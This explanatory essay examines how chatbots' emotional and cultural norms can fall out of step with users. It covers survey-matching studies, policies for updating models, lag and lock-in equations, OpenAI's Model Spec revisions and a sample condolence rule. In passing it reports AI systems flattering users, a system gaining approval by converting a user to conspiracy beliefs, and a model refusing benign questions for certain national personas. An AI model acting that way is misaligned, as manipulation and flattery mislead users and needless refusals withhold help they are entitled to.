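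They started with the seventh wave, carried out between 2017 and 2022 in 66 countries and territories. They removed questions that seemed unsuitable for a model, including factual ones and those about personal experience, and kept 144. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, then stated what percentage of people would choose each answer. Liu and colleagues scored each model against each country with

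score = average over questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's percentages into the country's. For a question with two options, the score is 1 minus the gap between the model's percentage and the country's for either option. In the example about the angry brother, a 2-point error would score 0.98 and a 17-point error 0.83.

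GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored from about 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar to 0.90 for the United States. It did not fit China especially well, and its scores varied across countries in a pattern similar to GPT-4's.

A high score can be hard to interpret alone, because some countries' opinions are close to those of most other countries. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the average of all countries' answers against each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as this average did, and matched some other wealthy countries better. It did worse than the average for most countries, including Chile, even though it scored 0.89 there. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Aya-23 did not beat the average for any country.

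The researchers then tried to steer the models towards ten countries, each of which had conducted the survey in a single language. They changed the language of the prompt, told the model to answer as a person from the country, or also gave it the country's real answers to five questions. These are the average scores of the eight models for two of the countries:

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
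| English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, answering as a person from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, answering as a person from the country | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| English, with the country's answers to five questions | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Local language, with the country's answers to five questions | 0.877 | 0.890 |

Switching from English to the local language improved the score in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across all models, countries and types of prompt. For Uruguay, the average score without other steering barely changed, from 0.863 to 0.864. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish prompt may steer a model towards Spanish-speaking countries in general.

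By contrast, in the emotion tests by Bhattacharyya, Dai and their colleagues, models sometimes did better with English prompts than with Spanish or Japanese ones. The conflict may not come from emotion itself, because the tests also differ in models and scoring. It is still a reason not to assume that a finding about opinions will hold for emotional norms.

To compare results over time, Liu and colleagues used the 75 suitable questions that appeared in all of the last three waves. The fifth wave ran from about 2005 to 2009 and the sixth from 2010 to 2014. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched the seventh and most recent wave best. Their scores also varied less between countries in that wave than in the earlier ones.

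The choice of countries may have exaggerated this result. Liu and colleagues included only countries where a model's score was within 0.02 of its score for the average of all countries. That left six for GPT-5, including Argentina and Japan, and seven for DeepSeek-R1, including Germany and the United States. Because the models did worse for most countries than for the average, this rule tended to select countries where they did unusually well on data from the seventh wave. Some of that success was probably luck that would not carry over to the fifth and sixth waves. Applying the rule to fifth-wave data instead, or using every country that took part in all three waves, would show how much the rule affected the result.

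If the pattern remains after that check, it would be consistent with models learning from contemporary raters, because people who judged responses in the early 2020s would share more opinions with survey respondents from 2017 to 2022 than with those from 2005. Liu and colleagues offer this as one explanation. Another they propose is that mobile internet and social media have produced far more text about recent opinions than about older ones. In that case, the base model's answers would already be closest to the latest wave, and the raters might have contributed little. The training text could also include the survey's published results, which matters because the prompt was about how people might respond, not about the model's own opinions.

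Testing the base models too would help to separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues tested only finished models.

Whatever the cause, the result does not show that models become obsolete after release. The seventh wave ended about three years before GPT-5 and the tested version of DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, so the comparison can't measure how well their answers fit people in 2026. It shows only that the answers fit people in 2020 better than people in 2007. If opinion changed slowly, a model trained in 2025 could match the seventh wave best and still match public opinion for years. To show obsolescence, researchers would need to find that the same models score lower against a survey conducted after their release.

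The subject matter is also a limit. We can learn little about how someone would want a friend to respond to a divorce from their views on whether men make better political leaders or how essential free elections are to democracy. Political opinions and emotional norms may change at different speeds, and in the 22-society comparison even crying and laughing moved in opposite directions.

None of these studies surveys people's emotional norms again after a model is trained and compares the model with the new answers. Such a study could start from the public 2023–2024 ratings of everyday behaviour, which cover crying, arguing, laughing and shouting in anger in 90 societies. Researchers could give the same items to a saved model from that period and repeat the survey in a few years. But these ratings concern behaviour such as crying on a bus. To test norms for chatbot replies, researchers would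 first have to collect baseline ratings from ordinary people.

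## Deciding whether a model should follow a change in norms

If repeated surveys show that people's emotional norms have moved away from a model's, the developer still has to decide whether to update the model. Norms can change for the worse, and surveys show only how many people have changed their minds, not whether the new norms are better.

Two invented examples show the difficulty. In the first, mourners come to expect a question about the person who died, and "I'm sorry for your loss" starts to sound cold without one. In the second, people grow more tolerant of public humiliation. A user tells a chatbot that he filmed a waiter crying over a dropped tray and posted the video with a mocking caption. When the developer collected its feedback, 30% of people approved of a reply that joined in the joke, and now 60% do.

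### Four possible policies

The developer could follow the current majority. The best argument for this is that conventions get their meaning from what people expect. If most mourners now find the old formula cold, it has become a poor condolence. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that standards of appropriate behaviour are often arbitrary, change over time and depend on social approval and disapproval. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, also want models to adapt as social norms shift, so that outdated training data does not guide their replies.

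Under the same policy, the chatbot would laugh at the waiter once approval passed 50%. Preference training can also amplify a small majority, so an updated model could go from lagging behind public opinion to exaggerating it.

Adapting to the user or community avoids imposing a majority's taste on everyone. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should not behave alike. Leibo and colleagues think societies work despite deep disagreements, so aligning a system with one set of values may impose some people's values on others. Stańczak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that recommends an evening in a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. Local adaptation could correct this mismatch even if no norm had changed. It also suits changes that reach some groups before others, since a user whose friends have adopted the new condolence could receive it while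 others still receive the old one.

The developer would have to identify the user's community, and the emotion tests described earlier give little reason to trust a simple instruction about nationality. A more serious problem is that the user's friends may find the video funny, but adapting to them gives no say to the waiter, who takes no part in the conversation. This is less of a problem with a condolence, which mostly concerns the person who receives it.

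A developer might prefer to keep the model's manner stable. Users can get to know a steady manner and allow for it, as they would with a reserved friend. Stability also keeps a developer from changing the model in response to noise that looks like a change in norms. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons across three to five sessions within two weeks. The 404 participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was difficult.

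In the medical ethics study, some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. The choices alone don't reveal the cause, because someone who considers fewer factors may have found a clearer principle or may just be bored. A developer who retrained a model after every survey would face the same problem.

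Keeping a model's norms fixed, however, favours whatever people preferred during the annotation period. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in".

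Finally, the developer could hold to a standard that doesn't depend on popularity. A chatbot with a rule against degrading people for entertainment will decline to do so whether 30% or 60% of people approve. The best argument for such a standard is that approval can result from bad conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the problem of people whose preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive environments. Waiters who have put up with mockery for years may say they don't mind it. Leibo and colleagues also accept that shared ideas of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour.

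Developers risk mistaking their own manners for ethics. The American experts who praised anger in the 1890s and those who later condemned it could each have written their advice into a standard. Such a standard is also little help with the condolence, because both versions treat the mourner with respect.

A model should probably follow the relevant community in the condolence example and hold to a standard in the humiliation example. Since no single policy handles both well, a developer needs some way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

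### When a new majority is a reason to change the model

What a new majority view means depends partly on why the developer asked people for their judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority.

Raters who extend the designers' judgment apply it to cases the designers have no time to consider. If the raters disagree with the designers, the designers can overrule them. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A new majority among such raters gives the designers no reason to change the model unless the designers have changed their minds too. But if the designers want the model to match the community's judgment, a new majority can be a reason to change it, because the raters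 are then reporting on views outside the company.

Raters can give developers evidence about a fact or about a community's beliefs and preferences. A representative panel's answers are good evidence of what a community finds offensive, and a change in those answers is a reason to think the community's standard has changed. For a question of fact, such as whether public mockery harms the person mocked, the raters' expertise and experience matter more than how many of them agree. If approval of the joke rises from 30% to 60%, the developer learns that more people approve, but almost nothing about the waiter's distress.

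Raters with authority have some right to decide how the model behaves, and Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Their decisions give the company a reason to follow them even if the company disagrees, though the raters' discretion may have limits. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and that the company probably must also consent.

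Applied to the two examples, the roles lead to different conclusions:

| What the raters do | A majority prefers the new condolence | A majority approves of joining in the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | No reason to change unless the designers agree | No reason to change unless the designers agree |
| Supply evidence of community standards | Strong reason to change | Shows that tolerance has grown, not that joining in is right |
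| Supply evidence of facts | Useful if mourners report what comforts them | Little weight without evidence about people who have suffered humiliation |
| Exercise authority | Reason to change | Reason to change, within any limits that protect the waiter |

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role according to what would make an answer correct. Designers can decide matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because the product is theirs. To judge whether a tone is culturally appropriate, they should look for evidence of the community's preferences. For political controversies, Coyne favours giving raters authority, since the decision needs democratic legitimacy.

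A condolence involves both style and cultural appropriateness. A company may choose a reserved voice for its chatbot, but it can't decide what a German or Mexican mourner finds cold. The humiliation example combines several questions. Whether the caption is offensive depends on community standards, and whether it hurts the waiter is a matter of fact. Perhaps people with authority should decide how to weigh other people's amusement against that hurt. Coyne suggests separating such questions and giving each its own raters and instructions, which would cost more than a single comparison of two replies.

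A company that selects raters because they agree with its researchers can't then present the raters' choices as the will of the public. Coyne warns that doing so may make the raters appear responsible when most of the responsibility still lies with the company. A developer who wants to justify an update by public opinion will therefore often need a new, representative panel.

### How an assistant could slow its users down

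Models learn norms from people, but chatbots may also influence those norms. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, the system helps to produce the signals it learns from. This can contribute to value lock-in, in which existing values persist because the systems that learned them also reinforce them.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this possibility with equations and simulations. They imagine a society in which norms keep changing and everyone has a personal assistant that learns from its user's past. Three quantities matter: the user's values V, the assistant's estimate of them M, and the environment E, which stands for the values that would currently serve the user best. In one dimension, each is a position on a scale, such as how openly people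 should show grief. Without social influence or random variation, the equations are

dV/dt = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = l(V − M)

Here a is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate, w is how fast the user learns from the environment, and l is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. Because M follows V with a delay, the assistant pulls the user towards their own past.

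Now let the environment move at a constant speed v. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed, with constant gaps between them. Setting dM/dt equal to v gives

V − M = v/l

Setting dV/dt equal to v as well, and substituting −v/l for M − V, gives

v = −a·v/l + w(E − V)

The user's lag behind the environment is therefore

E − V = v(1 + a/l)/w

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a user whose assistant has no pull lags the environment by 0.1. With a = 0.2 and l = 0.05, the term in brackets is 5 and the lag grows to 0.5. Since the environment moves 0.01 per time step, the user is 50 steps behind it instead of 10. The assistant is a further v/l = 0.2 behind the user, so it lags the environment by 0.7. The formula for the user's lag matches the paper's steady-state result, which in this notation is (a + l)v/(l·w), except that the paper's version has a minus sign because it subtracts the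 environment from the user.

The gap between user and assistant does not depend on a. Whether the pull is weak or strong, the user in this example sees an assistant that is 0.2 out of date, and can't tell from this how far they have both fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They set the probability of using the assistant at

P = e^(−γ(1 − s)(V − M)²)

where γ is the user's sensitivity to disagreement and s is how much the assistant hides it through sycophancy, or flattering agreement. With the paper's default γ of 5 and a gap of 0.2, the probability is 82% without sycophancy and 98% with s at 0.9. However, a stays the same even when people use the assistant less, so the equations may overstate the lag of users who give up on an outdated assistant.

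The simulations add sudden changes in norms, with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants in the standard setup. After a shock, the population took much longer to recover when a was above about 0.25 and l was below 0.1. In a further version, society's norms also respond to what people value. If k is the strength of that response, and v₀ is the speed at which outside forces alone would move the norms, they actually move at

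v₀ / [1 + (k/w)(1 + a/l)]

With k = 0.1 and the other values as before, norms move at a sixth of v₀, compared with half of v₀ without the assistant's pull. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because the assistants slow down both the users and the norms the users are trying to follow.

These equations describe an assistant that keeps learning about one user. A model with fixed weights and no memory of the user is closer to l = 0. The user's values then move at w/(a + w) of the environment's speed, or a third of it with the same numbers, and the gap keeps growing instead of settling at a constant lag.

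In another version, the company also pulls the assistant towards a fixed set of values. Suppose two communities have stable norms at +1 and −1, and the company pulls the assistant towards 0 with strength l. With a and w as before and no social influence, the communities' values settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The single standard halves the difference between the two cultures, although neither environment has changed. This result concerns cultural difference rather than outdated norms, but it is a drawback of the fourth policy if a company applies its standard to conventions such as condolence.

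The lag formula can't predict the behaviour of a real chatbot, because its time steps have no fixed length and the paper does not estimate a, l or w from real users. In the model, everyone has an assistant with the same settings, values change in proportion to the gaps, and no generation replaces another. The conclusion that any pull makes people worse off follows largely from the assumptions that the assistant always trails its user and that people do best when they match the environment.

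This last assumption matters most when deciding whether to update a model. A lag of 0.5 means that people give awkward condolences for longer if E is the new convention for condolence, but it slows their acceptance of cruelty if E is a growing tolerance of humiliation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their equations do not distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones, and that an anchor to older values may sometimes protect people.

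### Evidence that chatbots influence values

The lag formula also requires a > 0. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether an ordinary conversation affects people's values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for someone facing a real dilemma and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to support the participants' reasoning without recommending a decision. The others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations.

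The people who talked to a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale towards personal interests and away from social concerns, compared with those who read the list. The difference was close to zero by the third round, which involved no AI.

The experiment shows that a conversation can influence people's priorities even when it isn't meant to persuade them. But it doesn't support the equations' assumption that each assistant pulls its user towards that user's own past, because the participants moved in a common direction. The effect was also brief, although months of daily use might have a different result. Stronger effects may require deliberate persuasion. In an earlier study that Rahman and colleagues cite, five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments produced a shift that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Neither study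 measured emotional norms.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examine a loop that connects many users through one model. The model learns people's beliefs and repeats them, people become more confident in them, and the model learns from people again. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

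Their mathematical version has n people and one AI system, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. The people make their own noisy measurements and also listen to the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs and sends back the result. Each person treats the answer as independent information, although it already contains their own opinion, and so counts the same evidence twice. Let p be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and q the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The loop amplifies itself when

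n · p · q > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product of the group size and the two weights is 1, which is the threshold for lock-in. Raising both weights to 0.11 brings the product to 1.21, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. Below the threshold, people's estimates approach the truth. A large group does not guarantee lock-in, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

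Unlike an estimate of an unknown number, a convention for offering condolences may not be right or wrong. The risk for emotional norms is that a view that happened to be common early on becomes permanent because people keep hearing it back from a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, held opinions on four controversial topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. They repeatedly consulted an authority, which was the same model summarising the agents' own opinions. In all four simulations, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. Using one model for every agent may also have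 made agreement easier than it would be among people.

The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations by 167,062 people over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured diversity by how widely the concepts spread across the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

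The results were mixed. On the main measure, diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three version changes with usable data, although for one of them the effect was weak or reversed on some other measures. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and time. All six of its estimates pointed towards less diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant.

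A sudden bend in a trend is more informative than a gradual decline, because most other influences change smoothly. But a new model version also has different abilities, and people may start using it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why diversity dropped, and call their results early-stage evidence.

The data also can't show what users believed. Someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics this month may hold the same values as before. WildChat covers too little time to show that a change is permanent, and the study did not trace any user's opinion into a later model and back again. The study therefore found a possible early sign of lock-in, but it did not establish that lock-in occurred or that any emotional norm became fixed.

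### The case against rapid updating

Faster learning looks like a good remedy in the lag equations, where raising l from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the user's lag from 0.5 to 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues also propose an adaptive assistant that weakens its pull and learns faster when its user is far from the environment. They accept that a real system would have to estimate that distance from indirect signals, and that rapid adjustment could make its behaviour swing back and forth.

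A model that learns fast would follow a bad trend as readily as a good one. If users grew more tolerant of humiliation, their assistants would soon share that tolerance and stop slowing the change. In the Lock-in Hypothesis, learning more from users can even cause the problem. With 100 people and q at 0.1, doubling p from 0.08 to 0.16 raises the product of the three from 0.8 to 1.6, which takes the group across the threshold. Although l is a speed and p is a weight, a developer who often retrains a model on its users' latest preferences could increase both.

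A system that aims for approval may also score higher by changing what people want than by giving them what they already want. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system is scored by Bob's judgment at the time, so it loses 100 points for the first one it shows him and gains 100 for each one after that, because he has become a believer. After three, the total is 100, so a system that adds up approval over more than two steps does best by converting him.

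Judging everything by each person's original preferences would remove the reward for converting Bob, but it would also lock in Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

Rapid updating can also reward flattery. The man who posted the video may give a higher rating to a reply that calls it hilarious than to one that mentions the waiter. If the developer treats thousands of such ratings as a change in norms, the model may learn to please its users and ignore the people they harm. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

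Before following a new majority, a developer can check where it came from. Suppose approval of joining in the joke had risen by 30 points among heavy chatbot users but by only 5 among people who rarely use one. Chatbots might have contributed to the change, although the groups could differ in other ways, such as age. The developer could also ask people who have been filmed and mocked what they think, then check whether most people still approve after hearing their answers. The new condolence needs less caution, because if the developer adopts it too early, some mourners will get a question they did not expect, and the developer can change the wording back.

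## Changing emotional norms through written rules and prompts

A developer that wants its chatbot to ask mourners about the person who died can do this without collecting new comparisons. The quickest way is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model. The developer can also add sample replies to the prompt, or have software look up descriptions of local norms and insert them. Changing the language of the conversation also affects a model's answers, but doesn't always bring them closer to those its speakers would give. The developer can also revise its behaviour specification, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

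### Rules a model reads and rules it has to learn

Prompts, samples and retrieved norms all work through text that the model reads at the time of use. If θ stands for the model's weights, x for the user's message and c for the added text, the probability of a reply y changes from

π_θ(y | x) to π_θ(y | c, x)

Deleting the prompt restores the model's default behavior. Retraining changes the model's weights, so the new behavior appears even in conversations with no added text. A prompt is faster, cheaper and easier to undo, but it affects only the conversations that contain it. It also relies on what the model learned in training. An instruction to follow German custom is of little use to a model that has learned little about German mourning, but the same model can probably follow an instruction not to mention comforting memories.

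Models mostly have to be trained to follow a behaviour specification. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented a first draft, and the company says it trains its models to follow the document. A rule in the February 2025 version of the *Model Spec* requires the assistant to follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones, unless OpenAI instructs otherwise. Publishing a new version therefore doesn't update a chatbot already in service.

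A written specification may reflect the norms of a small group, just as preference data may reflect those of its raters. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules, but OpenAI says these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Writing a norm down does make it easier to find and dispute.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

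The February text and OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 27, 2025 differ on three subjects that matter for emotional norms:

| Subject | February 12, 2025 | October 27, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "Be empathetic", a user-level rule, includes warmth and gentleness | "Be warm", a guideline, favours frank friendliness and humour over "therapy speak" |
| Emotional reliance | No separate rule | "Respect real-world ties", a root rule, forbids relationships that undermine a user's desire for human contact |
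| Distress | A ban on encouraging self-harm, and a user-level rule on supportive conversations about mental health | The same, plus a ban on encouraging delusions or mania and advice on indirect signs of suicidal thoughts |

OpenAI also published a version in April, so the changes could have been made at any time between February and October. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

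The level of a rule determines who can change it. Users and developers can't override a root rule, but they can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction. Even a hint, such as the user's tone, can override a guideline. By October, warmth had its own guideline, although a separate user-level rule still called for an empathetic approach. Protection against emotional reliance became a root rule.

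OpenAI recommends the same reply to grief in both versions. A user whose father died last year worries that friends are tired of hearing about it. The reply explains that grief often lasts longer than people expect, then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or planting a tree. The explanation is a feeling rule about how long grief lasts, and the suggestions may suit some cultures better than others. OpenAI did change its example of a bad reply, making it clear that a polite opening is not enough. The February example began by telling the user that friends aren't therapists. The October example opens with "I'm so sorry to hear about the loss of your dad" and then dismisses the grief in much the same way.

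The October text also sets a default display rule, that the assistant should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. A user who expects a friend's sympathy may find this cold, but users can ask for a different tone. OpenAI has less freedom to adapt its own products to a country, because it promises that localisation in ChatGPT will not override anything above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. It could therefore adjust the humour for a country, but it couldn't drop the rule on real-world ties even if most people there wanted an exclusive companion.

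OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, more than three weeks before the date on the October revision of the Model Spec, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. The revised text therefore shouldn't be credited with that month's changes in ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI reported that the model update reduced responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the Model Spec revision as making longstanding goals more explicit. OpenAI may have trained the model on unpublished guidance, so the dates alone aren't enough to determine how the rules and the model influenced each other.

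Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations to test how closely OpenAI's models follow 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or more counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o is expected, because OpenAI revised the Model Spec after training its older models.

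The test had fewer than three conversations for each part on average, so these totals are weak evidence about any single rule, such as the one on warmth. The model with the highest score was also the grader. Above all, the test measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, so a condolence could follow them perfectly and still seem wrong to the recipient.

### When a cultural label brings a stereotype

The simplest way to adapt a model to a culture is to name the culture in the prompt. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the emotions that models predict. They told four models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Mistral and GPT-4o mini) to answer as people from 110 countries, 22 from each of five United Nations regions. Each persona named the main emotion it would feel in each of 7,665 events from an international survey published in 1994. They used three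 wordings of the persona instruction.

Changing only the persona's nationality changed the emotions the models predicted. For "a big fight with my parents", Gemma predicted anger for an American persona and sadness for a Zambian one. Across the models, personas from Asia and the Pacific were assigned more shame, and African personas more fear, joy and disappointment. Western European personas were assigned more embarrassment and regret, and Eastern European ones more frustration and disgust. Most of these regional differences were statistically significant.

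The models' explanations suggest where some of these differences came from. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama predicted that a Chinese person would feel shame and cited Confucian values. It predicted frustration for an Indian person, adding that such discussions would be common because of family expectations, and anxiety about the relationship for an American. The description of the event didn't mention Confucian values or the extended family. A model's explanations may not reveal how it reached its answer, but a user who received these could reasonably feel stereotyped.

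Kamruzzaman and colleagues then limited the models to the survey's seven emotions and compared their answers with those of respondents from 16 countries. These are the average scores for five of them, showing how often the models named the emotion that the respondent had reported:

| Country | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 93% | 75% | 36% | 34% |
| India | 97% | 93% | 55% | 50% |
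| Malawi | 97% | 89% | 66% | 65% |
| Sweden | 94% | 76% | 33% | 21% |
| United States | 95% | 87% | 65% | 20% |

The models often attributed shame to Asian personas, yet they missed about two thirds of the events that had made Chinese respondents ashamed. A model can predict an emotion more often for a nationality without correctly identifying which situations cause it.

Adding the persona's gender introduced another stereotype. The models predicted more anger and shame for men, and more sadness and fear for women. With a male persona, their score for anger in Malawi rose from 66% to 78%. But a model can raise its score for angry events by answering "anger" more often, and scores for joy and guilt fell almost everywhere.

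A label can also stop a model from answering. Llama refused about 6% of questions when given personas from Asia and the Pacific, and less than 4% for every other region. With a North Korean persona, it refused to respond even to an event about the joy of a father coming home after a long illness.

The study doesn't show whether the labels made the models less accurate overall, because its main results include no test without a persona. The survey has almost the same number of events for each emotion, so it can't show whether people in one country feel shame more often than people elsewhere. The survey answers, like the descriptions that Turdubaeva and Lee used, are too old to separate cultural error from changing norms. The four models were small, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The results are still good evidence that a nationality can replace a model's default with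 an assumption about the user. For example, a chatbot told only that a user is Chinese might console them for shame they never mentioned.

### Looking up local norms

Describing particular norms in a prompt gives a model more information than naming a nationality does. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) describes collections of norms that researchers have built, by hand or with software, from conversations, social media and government websites. A chatbot can search such a collection for entries relevant to the conversation and add them to the prompt. Developers can correct an entry without retraining the model. They should judge the result by the model's replies in conversation, because according to the survey these don't always match its answers to direct questions about norms.

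*Affective-CARA*, by Pussadeniya, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2025), is a more elaborate system of this kind. Its knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, connects cultural groups with emotions, ways of expressing them and situations that affect their expression. The graph started from StereoKG, a collection of 4,722 entries recording stereotypes about five nationalities and five religious groups. The researchers included these stereotypes partly so that the system could identify and reduce them, and also rated each emotion for how pleasant, intense and controlled it is.

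When a user writes, the system retrieves entries from the graph, combines them with the user's earlier emotional states and drafts a reply. It then scores the draft for agreement with the retrieved norms and for emotional coherence, and rewrites it if either score is too low. If the graph contains a false stereotype, this check could reject a reply that suits the user. The system also goes beyond prompting by using reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines cultural fit, emotional fit and user feedback.

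Pussadeniya and colleagues report a 61% reduction in cultural bias. Their measure is

bias = Σ P(c) log[P(c) / P_ideal(c)]

where P(c) is culture c's share of the responses from the graph, and P_ideal gives every culture an equal share. With two cultures at 90% and 10%, the bias is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37. At 50% each it is zero, even if everything the graph contains about both cultures is false. The reported fall from 0.72 to 0.28 therefore means that the system represents cultures more evenly. It doesn't mean that the system describes them more accurately.

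Human raters gave the system's replies 4.82 out of 5 for emotional appropriateness, compared with 3.12 for the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-Omni. But the paper doesn't describe the raters, so their norms are unknown. In a separate test with simulated interactions, the system's replies counted as culturally appropriate in 87% of scenarios, compared with 52% for Qwen.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the graph's geometry with a simpler one lowered the appropriateness score to 3.91, and removing the emotion ratings lowered it to 3.74. None of the reported variants removes only the cultural knowledge, so the experiment can't show how much the retrieved norms contributed. The researchers also didn't test whether the graph keeps up with changing norms, and they list detecting cultural drift as future work.

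### Rewriting one condolence rule

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for people in Germany and wants its condolences to suit them better. Its first attempt might be:

> The user is German. Offer condolences in a culturally appropriate way.

This has the same weakness as the nationality personas, because the model has to supply the content itself. It is also wrong about many of the users, since people who live in Germany come from many countries. And nobody can check whether a reply complies, because the rule doesn't describe one. A second attempt is more specific:

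> Germans prefer condolences that focus on sadness.

The research on sympathy cards offers some support for this, but as an average. The model could now apply the average to a user who wants to laugh about her father's terrible jokes. A better rule describes what the model should do and when it should stop:

> When a user says someone close to them has died, acknowledge the loss first. Do not say that memories will bring comfort or that the pain will pass unless the user has raised this. If the user asks for comfort, advice or practical help, give it. If the user describes how they want to mourn, follow that instead of this rule. Do not guess the user's nationality, religion or feelings.

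Under this rule, if a user writes that her father died on Tuesday, the model replies about the loss. If she adds "Please tell me it gets easier", the model comforts her. A user who wants to remember her father's jokes can do so without first explaining that she isn't a typical German. If a message suggests that the user may harm themselves, the model's safety rules take priority.

The company should keep a record with the rule, but outside the prompt. The record might give the adoption date as December 5, 2026, limit the rule to the service in Germany, and cite the comparisons of German and American sympathy cards as evidence. The company should also note that much of this evidence comes from students and cards, not from bereaved people using chatbots, and include a review date, perhaps a year later, and the exact wording the rule replaced. The rule corrects a possible cultural mismatch and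 doesn't imply that German norms have changed. The adoption date lets a later auditor repeat the comparison and check whether people's preferences have changed since.

Before release, the company can give the same saved model the same messages with and without the rule, and ask people in Germany to judge the replies without telling them which ones used the rule. The messages should include some from users who want comfort or humour. The company should also check replies on other subjects, because prompts that change a model's warmth can have unstable effects.

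If the rule works badly, the company can delete it and restore the old wording the same day. But if the company later trains the model on replies written under the rule, the model may learn the new condolence, and deleting the rule will then no longer remove it.

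## Retraining a model on newer preferences

If a developer doesn't want to rely on a prompt to change how a chatbot consoles people, they have to retrain the model on comparisons that reflect the newer norm. The old comparisons are still useful, because most of the norms they record may still hold. The developer has to keep those norms while replacing the few that have changed.

### Collecting new comparisons

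The most direct way to see which preferences have changed is to show new raters the same messages and replies as before. Few developers could afford to repeat everything, so they might start with items on which repeated surveys have found a change, and with items that split the original raters almost evenly, since a small shift there can reverse the majority. Some of the repeated items should be chosen at random. Otherwise the developer will find changes only where it already expected them.

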